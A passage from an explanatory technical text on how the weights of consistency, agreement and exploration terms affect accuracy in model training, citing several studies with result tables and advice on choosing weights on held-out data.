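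Each version should be run more than once. The improvement in Yuan and colleagues' Brier score ranged from 8.7% to 9.8% across three runs that differed only in their random seed, so a one-point gap between single runs of two versions could be due to the seed alone.

### How the weight affects accuracy

Zou and colleagues also tried several weights for the bonus.

| Weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
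|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 55.35 | 56.34 | 56.38 | 57.45 | 56.10 | 55.95 | 55.98 |

Scores were higher at every positive weight than at zero, and highest at the middle weight. But the middle weight scored only about a point higher than its neighbours, on the same benchmarks as the paper's main results, so some of its lead may be luck. The experiment is also a weak test of the trade-off between agreement and accuracy, because two matching wrong answers received no reward at any weight.

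Huang and colleagues found that a small reward for matching wrong answers improved results. Their method has the model answer twice from the same reasoning. Two right answers earned 1, one right answer earned 0.9 and two matching wrong answers earned 0.3, so the model still gained far more from getting one answer right than from repeating a mistake. Changing the 0.3 to 0 or 0.5 made the results worse.

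*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes training reward models, which score a chatbot's replies, to give more coherent scores as a reply unfolds. Too much weight on this coherence substantially lowered accuracy, and accuracy fell faster when training could also move the target than when the gradient through the target was stopped. In early trials, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that more weight on correct answers reduced the gain in consistency, while less weight risked a partial return to answering "Yes" every time.

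Yuan and colleagues give the clearest evidence that accuracy and consistency can change separately. The table shows changes relative to the original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements. The two kinds of contradiction are probabilities that should sum to 1 but don't, and order violations, such as giving a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%.

| Method | Brier score | Sums that aren't 1 | Order violations |
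|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Training without the consistency term | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Smallest adjustment that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last two methods were both perfectly consistent, but one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. The consistency term removed many contradictions without significantly affecting accuracy, so the accuracy gain must have come from elsewhere. Much of it depended on giving the model the reasoning behind each forecast, since without that reasoning the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. However, when Yuan and colleagues removed the consistency term, they gave its weight to the accuracy term, doubling the accuracy weight from 0.33 to 0.66. A run that kept the accuracy weight at 0.33 would show more directly whether the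 consistency term reduces accuracy.

The effect of a weight can also be abrupt. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, studied training that rewards agreement with the majority but adds a bonus for rare answers to counteract it. According to their analysis, when one answer already leads, the model collapses onto a single answer unless the bonus's weight exceeds 1/log(G − 1), where G is the number of answers sampled together. Above that threshold, which is about 0.37 for 16 answers, the model keeps producing several answers. The threshold is two to three times higher if the bonus is added after the algorithm has rescaled the rewards, so a weight that works in one training setup may fail in another.

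On a set of mathematics problems, the bonus raised the share of problems with at least one right answer among 32 samples, but lowered the accuracy of a single answer. The first measure matters more if a program can check the samples, and the second if a user sees only one reply. The developer should decide between these measures before comparing weights, choose the weight on one set of labelled questions, and report the result on another.
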